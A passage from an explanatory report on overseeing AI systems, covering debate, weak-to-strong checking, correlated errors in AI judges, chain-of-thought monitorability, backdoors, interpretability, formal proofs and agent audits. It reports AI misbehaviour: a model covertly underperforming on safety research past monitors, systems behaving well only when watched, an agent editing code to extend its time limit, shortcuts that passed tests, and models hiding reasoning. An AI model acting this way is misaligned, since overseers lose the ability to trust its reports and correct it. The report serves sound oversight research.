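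An earlier Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), had more success with fact-checking. An AI fact-checker correctly rated 87.7 per cent of 1,918 AI-written sentences, and people, by majority vote, 80.6 per cent. The researchers then replaced the AI's ratings with the human ones only for the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. People were right on 71.3 per cent of these and the AI on 60.5 per cent, so the combined accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent.

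Giving people the search results and quotations the AI had found raised it further, to 91.3 per cent. When they also received the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. As the raters gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, so an organisation would have to repeat such tests periodically.

Handing over the doubtful cases worked here because the AI fact-checker was less confident when it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks. On these, the model tested was about equally confident in its right and wrong answers, and combining it with people added only 0.4 points.

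Evidence can help AI reviewers too. OpenAI found that a model reviewing code caught more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could open the whole codebase and run the program instead of reading only the changed lines. But Anthropic's check got worse when it also received the agent's messages and the results of its commands. Human and AI reviewers probably gain more from facts they can verify than from someone else's account of them.

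### Critiques and debates

Some work is too long or too difficult for a person to judge even with plenty of time. A model can help by writing a critique that points out possible flaws, since confirming a flaw is often easier than finding it. An engineer who can't read 4,500 lines of code can still run the program on the one input that, according to the critique, will crash it. This test is necessary because models sometimes report flaws that don't exist.

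In a debate, two models defend opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 in the hope that a false claim would be harder to defend against an equally capable opponent. The judge could then reach the right answer even when unable to work it out alone.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this in experiments with 507 people. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technical developments, and roughly half of the participants started with a false belief about their topic. In the main debate experiment, each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single model argued for one statement, accuracy did not improve.

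This shows that debate can correct false beliefs, but 57.6 per cent accuracy is not much better than chance. Combining the votes of several judges, weighted by their confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3 per cent.

The single model was also a weak comparison, because the researchers told it which statement to defend and half of those statements were false. A person who consults a model normally wants its own best answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of human oversight, reports that there was no known public test in which any such method, with human judges, had outperformed asking a modern model for its best answer. Carro and colleagues didn't make that comparison, so it's still unclear whether a busy overseer should set up a debate or just ask a model.

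Many researchers use a weaker AI model as the judge, partly to imitate a person overseeing a more capable system. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems with known answers. Adding a critic helped the judge in three pairs, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge verified the critic's objections instead of repeating them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

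Debate can also be part of training. Models trained on a judge's scores may learn to convince the judge instead of being right, as can happen with raters who prefer confident wrong answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct solutions eventually fell. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, up from 72.6 per cent without one, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the known correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers.

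The critic needed a word limit, though. Without one, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer text. Even the debate needed oversight from researchers who knew the right answers and could tell that something was wrong.

### When the checker is less capable

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight changes with the gap in ability. They had AI models play four games in which a "guard" tries to stop an opponent from succeeding:

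- In the debate game, the guard judges which of two debaters is right.
- In Mafia, a party game, the guards have to work out which player is secretly eliminating the others.
- In the code game, the guard inspects a program for a fault that the opponent has hidden in it.
- In the wargame, the guard tries to prevent a simulated AI system from escaping a company's control.

Engels and colleagues rated the players with the Elo system used in chess. If G is the guard's rating in a game and H the opponent's, the guard's chance of winning is

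1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A guard wins half the time against an equally rated opponent and about 1 game in 11 against one rated 400 points higher. The researchers also compared these ratings with each model's general rating, which comes from users' votes on which of two models gives the better answer, to estimate how often a guard would succeed against an opponent rated 400 points higher in general ability. The estimates were 51.7 per cent for debates, 13.5 per cent for Mafia games, 10.0 per cent for code inspections and 9.4 per cent for wargames. The debate figure is only slightly better than guessing, which would be right half the time.

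These estimates already allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The gap at each stage is smaller, but every stage has to succeed. If four stages each have a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is only 66 per cent. The estimated success rates fall further for larger gaps.

The figures are not odds for real systems, because the games are simple, the models were acting out roles, and no people served as guards. People would have noticed many of the hidden faults easily. The differences between the games may be more useful. In the debate game and the wargame, more capable models were better guards but hardly better opponents. In the code game, greater ability helped the opponent more. How well oversight holds up as systems improve may therefore depend on how an organisation checks them.

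### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Using an equally capable model as the checker closes the gap in ability, but capable models tend to make similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this similarity with a refined version of a standard formula:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

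In the standard version, two models count as agreeing on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree on 82 per cent of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91 per cent, κ is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 means they always agree. The refined version also accounts for whether the models give the same wrong answer and how much probability they assign to each option.

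Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without access to the correct answers. The markers gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Some of this is legitimate, since accurate models resemble each other by giving the same correct answers, but the link persisted after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The researchers measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and did not establish what causes the similarity.

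*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in the results of 71 models on a public test. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. Buying the checker from another vendor may therefore protect a customer less than expected.

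Suppose two checks each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1 per cent. If the errors have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is

0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9

Shi and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.60 between two AI models and 0.41 between people and models. If each checker alone missed 10 per cent of dangerous actions, two AI checks would both miss 6.4 per cent, while an AI check and a person would both miss 4.7 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, because the correlations come from different tasks and people may miss far more than 10 per cent. Anthropic's testers missed 86 per cent.

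Checking answers for contradictions can reveal some errors even when no one knows the right answer, because a model that accepts both a statement and its opposite must be wrong about one of them. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this fails when models share a mistake and apply it consistently. Their answers are then consistent both within each model and across models, and an overseer could easily take this as confirmation.

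### Who checks the checker

Emre Kazim, a co-founder of the AI governance company Holistic AI, argues that AI has to oversee AI because people are too slow. In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026), he gives the example of a fraud detection system that evaluates millions of transactions an hour. His company has a commercial interest in this view, but a simple calculation supports it. If each review took three minutes, checking even one million transactions an hour would require 50,000 people working continuously.

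The obvious objection is that people who can't tell whether one system is right may not be able to tell whether its checker is right either. Kazim replies that no system should monitor itself, that people should set the rules, and that every action should be logged and reversible. Separating the systems removes a conflict of interest, but both can still make the same mistakes. Automated monitors can also fail without their owners noticing until later. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly missed one model covertly underperforming on safety research.

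Even so, an automated check is easier to test than a person. An organisation can run the same thousand dangerous commands through it after every update, whereas a person would get tired or remember them. Outsiders can test it too. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research design attacks on its check, then improved the check and had Apollo test it again with attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The improved check caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those that the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, misses fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The attacks were artificial and deliberately difficult, so neither figure is the miss rate in everyday use.

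The chain of checkers also has to end somewhere. Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, describes oversight as nested control loops, in which each overseer is part of a larger loop that needs its own overseer, up to the board of directors and the regulators. His main interviews were with ten managers in Spain in 2023, and he reports no AI system overseen only by another AI system. The sample is small and predates today's agents. But his main reason, that a person at the highest level has to answer for what the organisation does, still applies.

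Those people have to decide what the checker should allow, though they don't need to repeat its work. By default, Claude Code's check has more than twenty rules for blocking actions and trusts only the project the user is working on. Users can add trusted locations, prohibitions and exceptions. A careless exception can make the other rules ineffective, so auto mode ignores any existing permission broad enough to let the agent run any code.

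People also have to review the cases the checker passes on, and the false-alarm rate largely determines how many reviewers an organisation needs. If it sent every blocked action to a person, 10,000 harmless actions a day would produce 40 cases at a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, or a little over three hours of work at five minutes each. The quick filter's rate of 8.5 per cent would produce 850 cases and about 71 hours of work. The person deciding each case should see the evidence before the checker's verdict.

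Finally, someone has to audit the checker. If it normally misses 11 per cent of dangerous commands, an auditor who plants 200 a month should expect about 22 misses, and 40 would be a clear sign that something has changed. The checker's developers shouldn't know the planted commands in advance, or they may improve its performance only on those. Since planted commands test only for known dangers, the auditor should also read a random sample of the actions the checker let through.

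## Whether opaque neural networks can be overseen

An auditor can test a neural network that checks for dangerous commands by planting some and counting how many it misses, without understanding how the network works. Some researchers doubt that this is enough, because they think people need to understand a system to oversee it properly.

### Three versions of the claim

In *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?*, an editorial in a biotechnology journal, Holzinger, Zatloukal and Müller (2025) argue that the complexity of large neural networks undermines people's ability to understand AI systems and make decisions about them. They conclude that complete oversight "may no longer be viable in certain contexts", but that well-chosen measures can preserve accountability and safety.

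Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further. He argued in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and in *On monitorability of AI* (2024) that they cannot reliably monitor it either. By monitoring he means something demanding: predicting a system's advanced capabilities and unsafe effects, and intervening, before they occur. He writes it as a function:

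M(A): I → P(U)

Here A is the AI system, I is the set of inputs it might receive, U is the set of advanced capabilities it might have, and P(U) is the set of all combinations of those capabilities. The monitor has to identify the right combination in advance for every input. Just 20 possible capabilities give about a million combinations.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, also uses the word "monitorability", but for something much easier to achieve. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In this sense, a hospital can monitor its head-scan tool fairly well without predicting any of its outputs.

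The claim that people cannot oversee neural networks might mean that they cannot follow every step of a network's computation, that they cannot predict every output, or that they cannot catch and stop harmful outputs. If oversight counts as successful when it reduces harm, only the third would make it impossible.

People can oversee a neural network by checking its results, even though they cannot follow every step of its computation. Someone doing one multiplication per second would need more than 30 years to work through a network with a billion weights once. Hospitals can similarly count a surgeon's complications, and suspend a surgeon who has too many, without tracing the signals in the surgeon's brain.

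People also cannot predict every output. Yampolskiy points to abilities that developers discover only after training, and quotes Ganguli and colleagues, who note that a capability can remain unknown until someone provides an input that elicits it. He acknowledges research suggesting that early forms of such abilities exist in smaller models, but reasonably replies that this doesn't help with abilities nobody tests for. Still, a radiologist who can't predict what the tool will write about the next scan can read the report before acting on it.

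Yampolskiy lists dozens of obstacles, and they support different versions of the claim. The table covers the main ones.

| Obstacle | Prevents people from following every step? | Prevents them from predicting every output? | Prevents them from catching harmful outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks have billions of weights | Yes | Often | No |
| New abilities appear unexpectedly | No | Yes | Only if nobody checks for them |
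| The only way to learn what a complex system will do may be to run it | No | Yes | No, if someone can check the output before it takes effect |
| Machines act faster than people react | No | No | Yes, if outputs take effect at once |
| A system may behave well only while people are watching | No | Yes | Yes, if people rely on its past record |
| Whoever trained the network may have hidden a trigger in it | Yes | Yes | Yes, if nobody can test the output independently |

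Speed is less of a problem if the organisation holds outputs back for approval or sets automatic limits in advance, such as a maximum payment.

Deception is harder to deal with. Yampolskiy quotes Hendrycks and Mazeika on Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to reduce emissions only during tests. An AI system that can recognise a test might do something similar, and statistical limits calculated from a thousand clean test cases would then be poor evidence of its behaviour in use. This is a good reason not to rely only on tests before release. It is a weaker objection to checking each action, because a system has to issue a command to delete a database, and a checker can inspect that command.

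Goldwasser and colleagues showed mathematically that whoever trains a classifier can plant a hidden trigger, or backdoor, in it. Anyone with the right key can then change the classifier's answer for any input by altering the input slightly. In the strongest version, even someone with full access to the network's code cannot feasibly distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one. A hospital that buys a network from a company it does not trust therefore cannot rule out a backdoor by testing or inspecting it. But if a manipulated scan makes the network report "no bleeding", a radiologist who looks at the scan can still see the bleeding.

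Yampolskiy concludes only that people cannot reliably foresee some capabilities, and he does not derive a theorem from his definition. He calls continuous monitoring after release crucial and recommends measures such as logs, deliberate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses, and AI systems that monitor each other. He regards these as partial remedies, but they would be pointless if people could never catch harmful outputs.

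### What the halting problem rules out

Yampolskiy also takes inspiration from proofs in computer science. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI*, he compares his project to Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will stop or run for ever.

Turing proved his result by contradiction. Suppose a program H could examine any program and its input and always report correctly whether the program would stop. Someone could then write a program D that takes a program's text, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. D runs for ever if H reports that the program would stop, and stops if H reports that it would run for ever. When D is given its own text, whatever H reports about D is wrong, so H cannot exist.

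In the 1950s, the mathematician Henry Rice extended this to almost everything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. According to Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a particular property, unless all computable functions have the property or none do. "Never gives instructions for making a poison" is such a property, so nobody can build a safety tester that gives the right answer for every program.

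But a hospital overseeing a head-scan tool only needs to know about one program, and Rice's theorem leaves open whether someone can prove that a particular program is safe. The theorem also depends on programs being able to run without any limit on time or memory. A trained network like the one in the head-scan tool performs a fixed number of calculations on an image of fixed size and then stops. In principle, a computer could run it on every possible image and list the results, so a procedure can determine whether it ever gives a certain output.

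An AI agent comes closer to the programs Turing had in mind, because it can repeat its steps indefinitely and store notes in files. But its operator can limit the number of steps and the size of the files, which makes the number of possible runs finite again. Yampolskiy cites a related result by van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, who found that an observer cannot always tell from a robot's program whether it will obey given rules in every interaction with other robots or people. An overseer can still do useful work with a much weaker guarantee.

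### What verification tools can prove

Trying every image is possible only in principle. In a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, each of the 784 pixels can take 256 shades, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible images, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

A proof can cover many images at once, though. Suppose a unit in a network takes two pixel values, x and y, and calculates 2x − y. If x is between 0.4 and 0.5 and y is between 0.1 and 0.2, the result must be between 0.6 and 0.9. A verification program can calculate such ranges for every unit, layer by layer. If the lowest possible final score for "bleeding" is above the highest possible final score for "no bleeding", the network's output is "bleeding" for every image within the starting ranges.

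The ranges tend to get wider from layer to layer, partly because this method ignores how the units' values depend on each other. Two units may never both reach their maximum for the same image, but the method treats this as possible. The final ranges often overlap, and then the program cannot reach a conclusion.

An exact method has to consider more cases. In one common type of network, each unit passes on its result if it is positive and zero otherwise. If you know which units are passing on zero, the rest of the calculation is simple algebra, but 300 such units have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of zero and positive results. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification of these networks is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that anyone who finds an input that breaks a rule can quickly show that it does, but nobody knows a method that is quick in every case at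 finding such an input or showing that none exists.

This result is about the worst case, and many real cases are easier. In the same work, Katz and colleagues used a tool called Reluplex to prove safety properties of networks that have 300 of these units and give advice on avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

Newer tools combine ranges with a search through the remaining cases. α,β-CROWN, which has repeatedly won the international competition for neural network verification, can handle image classifiers with millions of weights. Usually it has to prove something narrow, such as that small changes in the brightness of one image's pixels do not change the label. Large language models have thousands of times more weights, and the properties people care about, such as honesty, are much harder to express in a formula.

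Such a proof also does not show that the label is right. If the head-scan tool labels a bleed as healthy tissue, the proof may only guarantee that it will make the same mistake when the scan is slightly brighter. To prove that the tool is always right, someone would first have to define mathematically which images show a bleed, and the hospital could then use that definition instead of the network.

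### Explanations of single outputs

A less ambitious approach is to show the overseer which parts of the input led to an output. Suppose the head-scan tool gives an 80 per cent probability of haemorrhage. Software can cover a small patch of the scan and run the tool again. If the probability falls to 30 per cent, that patch strongly affected the result. The software can repeat this for every patch and produce a heatmap that colours the important areas red.

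A heatmap shows which part of an image led to a network's finding, but not whether the network classified it correctly. Calcium deposits and fresh blood both look bright on a CT scan. If the tool misclassifies a deposit as blood, the heatmap will correctly highlight the deposit, and a busy doctor may take this as confirmation of a bleed.

Explanations can also fail to describe the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, which destroyed what the networks had learned. Some popular explanation methods still produced very similar heatmaps, which mostly picked out edges in the image and could easily have convinced a viewer.

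In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (2024), Cecil and colleagues tested whether explanations help people reject bad advice. They ran five experiments with 1,403 students and human resources employees, who received both correct and incorrect advice about applicants. In three of the experiments, some participants also saw heatmaps or charts that explained the AI's advice. Incorrect advice made people's decisions worse, and the explanations did little to prevent this.

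Later evidence, including the Joint Research Centre experiment, supports the same conclusion. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear evidence that explanations improved the results of people and AI systems working together. Giving people evidence they can check for themselves may help more, as it did at first in the Google DeepMind fact-checking study.

Explanations are probably more useful to developers and to people who monitor a system over time. A single heatmap that highlights the corner of a scan is easy to dismiss. But if 200 heatmaps from one hospital all highlight the corner where its scanner prints a serial number, the developers know that the network has learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. They can then remove the number from the scans and retrain the network.

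### What researchers can see inside a network

Interpretability researchers try to find out what the calculations inside a network represent. One of their simpler tools is a probe. To build one, researchers might give a language model 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements, record the numbers that the units in one layer produce for each, and look for a formula that separates the two groups. If the formula also works on new statements, that layer contains information about whether a statement is true, and a monitoring system can apply the formula while the model runs.

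Probes take little compute because they use internal values the model has already computed. But a probe detects whatever distinguished its training examples. If most of the false statements in the training set were about geography, the probe might partly be detecting geography. Researchers can test this by changing the model's internal values and seeing whether its answers change as expected.

A more ambitious method traces how one internal feature affects the next. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used it to show that a language model writing a rhyming couplet chose the rhyming word before it wrote the line. When the same model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum while another computed the last digit. Asked how it had done this, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. The researchers got satisfying results for only about a quarter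 of the prompts they tried, and even those results captured only part of what the model was doing.

By 2026, overseers could use model internals as one of several kinds of evidence, but not yet as a substitute for the others. For *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), researchers at UK AISI interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, academia and campaign groups. The paper distinguishes five sources of evidence about AI systems, including behaviour, written reasoning and internals, and describes how each could become less informative as AI develops.

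Many deployers have no access to a model's internals. A hospital that uses a model over the internet receives only its outputs, so it depends on the provider to build probes and report the results. When drawing up the contract, the hospital can ask which harmful behaviours the provider monitors with probes and how many false alarms they raise.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps are in ordinary language, so a person or another AI system can read them. If an agent writes "the test keeps failing, so I will delete the test", the overseer learns about the plan before the agent deletes the test.

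The text can be informative because a model can do only a limited amount of calculation for each word it produces. On a long problem, it has to write down intermediate results to use them later, as people do with long division. On easier problems it may not need to write anything, and the example of 36 and 59 shows that its description of its method can be wrong.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that companies use chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other safety methods. They warned that it, like all known methods, misses some misbehaviour, and that it may be fragile. Developers could unintentionally make the reasoning text less informative, so the researchers asked them to consider this when deciding how to build and train models.

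OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined which decisions affect how well a model's written reasoning can be monitored. The researchers measured how well models reason without writing anything down, and how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Both abilities concern overseers, because a model that can solve a hard problem without writing out its reasoning has less need to reveal its plan, and a model that can keep a certain word out of its reasoning when told to might also be able to keep out a plan.

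Models that were better at predicting text were also better at reasoning silently, and some changes in the design of the network had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could give models more control over their reasoning. Companies use all of these to make models more capable, so OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. The researchers call silent reasoning and control over reasoning imperfect indicators of how hard a model is to monitor, and a model that could hide its reasoning may not do so.

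UK AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own pre-release tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The institute's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), mentions recent incidents in which agents did not behave as intended, including one during the institute's own testing.

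This evidence supports part of the sceptics' case. Later models' reasoning may be harder to read than that of earlier ones, so an oversight plan that depends on reading it could stop working when the provider replaces the model. But even if the reasoning is unreadable, monitors can still see harmful commands and review the results an agent produces, as Anthropic's check for Claude Code does without seeing the agent's explanations.

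### Checking the output instead

The main reply to the sceptics is that people can check a network's output without understanding how the network produced it. This works best in mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete proof of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and experts took months to verify it. Claude, working largely by itself, took 11 days to write its version, which has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

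No one could read all of that, but they don't need to, because Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of who or what wrote it. People still have to read the statement of the theorem to check that it is the right one, but the statement is short.

The same approach works for some software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for faults by running programs on large numbers of unusual inputs, a method known as fuzzing. Fuzzing can find an input that crashes a program, but it cannot show that no such input exists.

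Claude turned existing tests into general statements and proved them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the statements cover 239 starting points for tests. Each proof shows that on any input under 64 megabytes the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, while the number of small greyscale images has only 1,889, so the number of inputs alone does not make a proof impossible. A proof can deal with software one part at a time because programmers write it in parts that each have a purpose, but a trained network has no such parts to rely on.

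Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. At one line per second, a person would need 50,000 hours to read them. The Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports that one program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction. OpenNET also reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of faults that fuzzing had missed, including one in which certain inputs made a widely used library write past the end of its memory.

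The guarantees hold for a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. RISC-V is easier to model than x86, the processor type in most office computers and servers. The restriction to RISC-V may not last long, because a week later Leip (2026) announced a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. Leip works for a company that sells security reviews, but anyone with the right software can check the published proof.

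### What a valid proof can miss

A proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain what can go wrong when an AI system writes a description of a program, a statement about the program and a proof of that statement, and nobody reviews the description or the statement. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells such reviews, but their examples are easy to check.

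In one case, researchers gave an AI system a deliberately false claim, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is 9 × 5, or 45. The system translated the claim into Lean but specified that x was a natural number (a non-negative whole number). No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Lean would be right to accept the proof, but a reader who saw only that the proof had passed would be misled about the original claim.

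Tolmach and Klaus cite several studies that found similar problems. In one, an AI agent wrote graduate-level mathematical statements. Lean could process 89.5 per cent of them, but only 60.5 per cent had the intended meaning. In another, AI models described real software systems in a formal language. Almost all the descriptions had correct syntax, but they matched the code's behaviour only about 46 per cent of the time. AI judges do not fully solve this, since in a third study they missed a quarter of the faulty statements.

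The project with the 123 libraries avoided some of these problems because Claude worked on the compiled code itself and started from tests that people had already written. But "does not crash" is a modest requirement, since a hospital's booking program could meet it and still send one patient's results to another.

Programmers call such a fault a logic bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that software with a logic bug breaks an implicit rule about how it should work, but rarely fails in a way that automated tools can detect. For example, an online shop that accepts the same discount code twice runs without any error message. To catch the fault, someone has to know that a customer should get the discount only once, and has to have written that rule down or thought to check for it.

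For many uses of AI, nobody can write down a rule that determines whether, for example, an applicant is suitable for a job, a summary leaves out something important, or advice is wise. Some of these judgements can be tested later. A second scan or an operation, for instance, may show whether the head-scan tool was right. Others, such as the rejection of a job applicant, can never be tested, so the overseer has to rely on personal judgement.

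A partial test can still help. Pharmacy software can block any dose above the safe maximum for a patient's weight, without any information about how the AI system chose the dose. It will not block the wrong drug at a safe dose, but it will block every overdose that its rule covers, including those a tired pharmacist would have approved. Designers can look for several such rules and leave the overseer's limited attention for what the rules cannot test.

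### Choosing a model that people can read

Where there is no good test of the output, it may be better to avoid an opaque network. A bank, for example, can use a scorecard that adds points for a steady income and subtracts points for missed payments. A reviewer can recalculate the score by hand, and a rejected customer who sees the calculation can point out that a payment counted as missed was made on time.

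Caruana and colleagues describe a well-known case for readable models in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, researchers trained several programs to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. A set of readable rules trained on the same data included the surprising rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk. This was true in the data because hospitals had usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. Using the rule to send them home would have put them in danger.

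An overseer who checked the predictions against the hospital's records would have found them accurate and missed the problem, which someone reading the rules could discover in seconds. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients, even though it was the most accurate program, because it might have learned the same rule and others that nobody had noticed.

That decision meant giving up some accuracy. When one patient who died was compared with one who survived, the neural network gave the higher risk to the one who died 86 per cent of the time. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors, did so 77 per cent of the time. Caruana and colleagues later developed a readable model that shows the effect of each factor as a curve, and found it about as accurate on pneumonia data as the opaque methods they compared it with. So the loss of accuracy depends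 on the task and sometimes disappears, especially when the data are in a table of meaningful facts such as age and blood pressure.

Simple rules are harder to find for images, sound and free text. A single pixel has no meaning of its own, and no one has found a short list of rules that recognises a bleed on a scan as well as a neural network does. A model made of simple rules can also be too large to read in practice. Every branch of a decision tree with 10,000 branches is open to inspection, but nobody will read them all.

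People may still miss a model's mistakes even when they can read the model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 participants, many of whom estimated the prices of flats with the help of a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at spotting its large errors on unusual flats, apparently because the extra information distracted them. A hospital or bank may therefore do better to have specialists study the readable model carefully before release, as with the rule about asthma, and to give the people who check individual cases a simpler screen.

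Suppose an opaque model gets 500 of 10,000 loan decisions wrong and a readable one gets 700 wrong. Judged by accuracy alone, the readable model is worth choosing only if people prevent over 200 more errors with it than with the opaque one. A bank might reasonably choose it anyway, because the bank could then tell customers the actual reason for a refusal. For head scans, the opaque model's accuracy advantage would be far larger, and a patient with a bleed would care more about getting the diagnosis than knowing the reason for it.

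## Whether people can oversee agents and groups of agents

A bank employee who checks a loan decision has one output to judge, whereas an AI agent may take fifty actions and change its plan several times before it delivers a result. Groups of agents are harder still to oversee, because their actions can combine to cause harm even when each one looks acceptable.

### From goal to plan to execution

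*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) uses the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a person asks of an agent and what the agent does. The person gives a goal, a language model turns it into a plan, and the agent carries out the plan with its tools. The model may misunderstand the goal or base the plan on a false assumption, and the agent may meet an obstacle and improvise. People who use an agent therefore delegate the choice of method as well as the work.

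In 2024, the software company Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, a system meant to automate research. The testers limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology lab that tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary research tasks in a way scientists would accept. They distinguish between auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it live, and steering it beforehand.

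An agent was asked to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly's data to represent them all. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the agent's numbers fell within the permitted margin and it passed the test. Researchers noticed the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. With another group of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong result.

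Such audits can take a long time. Passi and Singh describe Magentic-One, a system of five agents, answering the question of which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Reading them at 250 words a minute takes about half an hour, which may be longer than it would take to find the answer without the agents.

To monitor the agents, the laboratory's lead researcher looks for a few signs that an analysis has gone wrong. In a task about how flies walk, he plots the positions of the left and right front legs, which should move alternately. If the two lines rise and fall together, something is wrong with the data. But the plot doesn't reveal every fault. The programming language Python starts counting at zero and MATLAB starts at one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame,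 and the plot will still look plausible. The team examined its test runs afterwards instead of watching them continuously, so this case suggests what a live monitor could look for but not how many errors it would catch.

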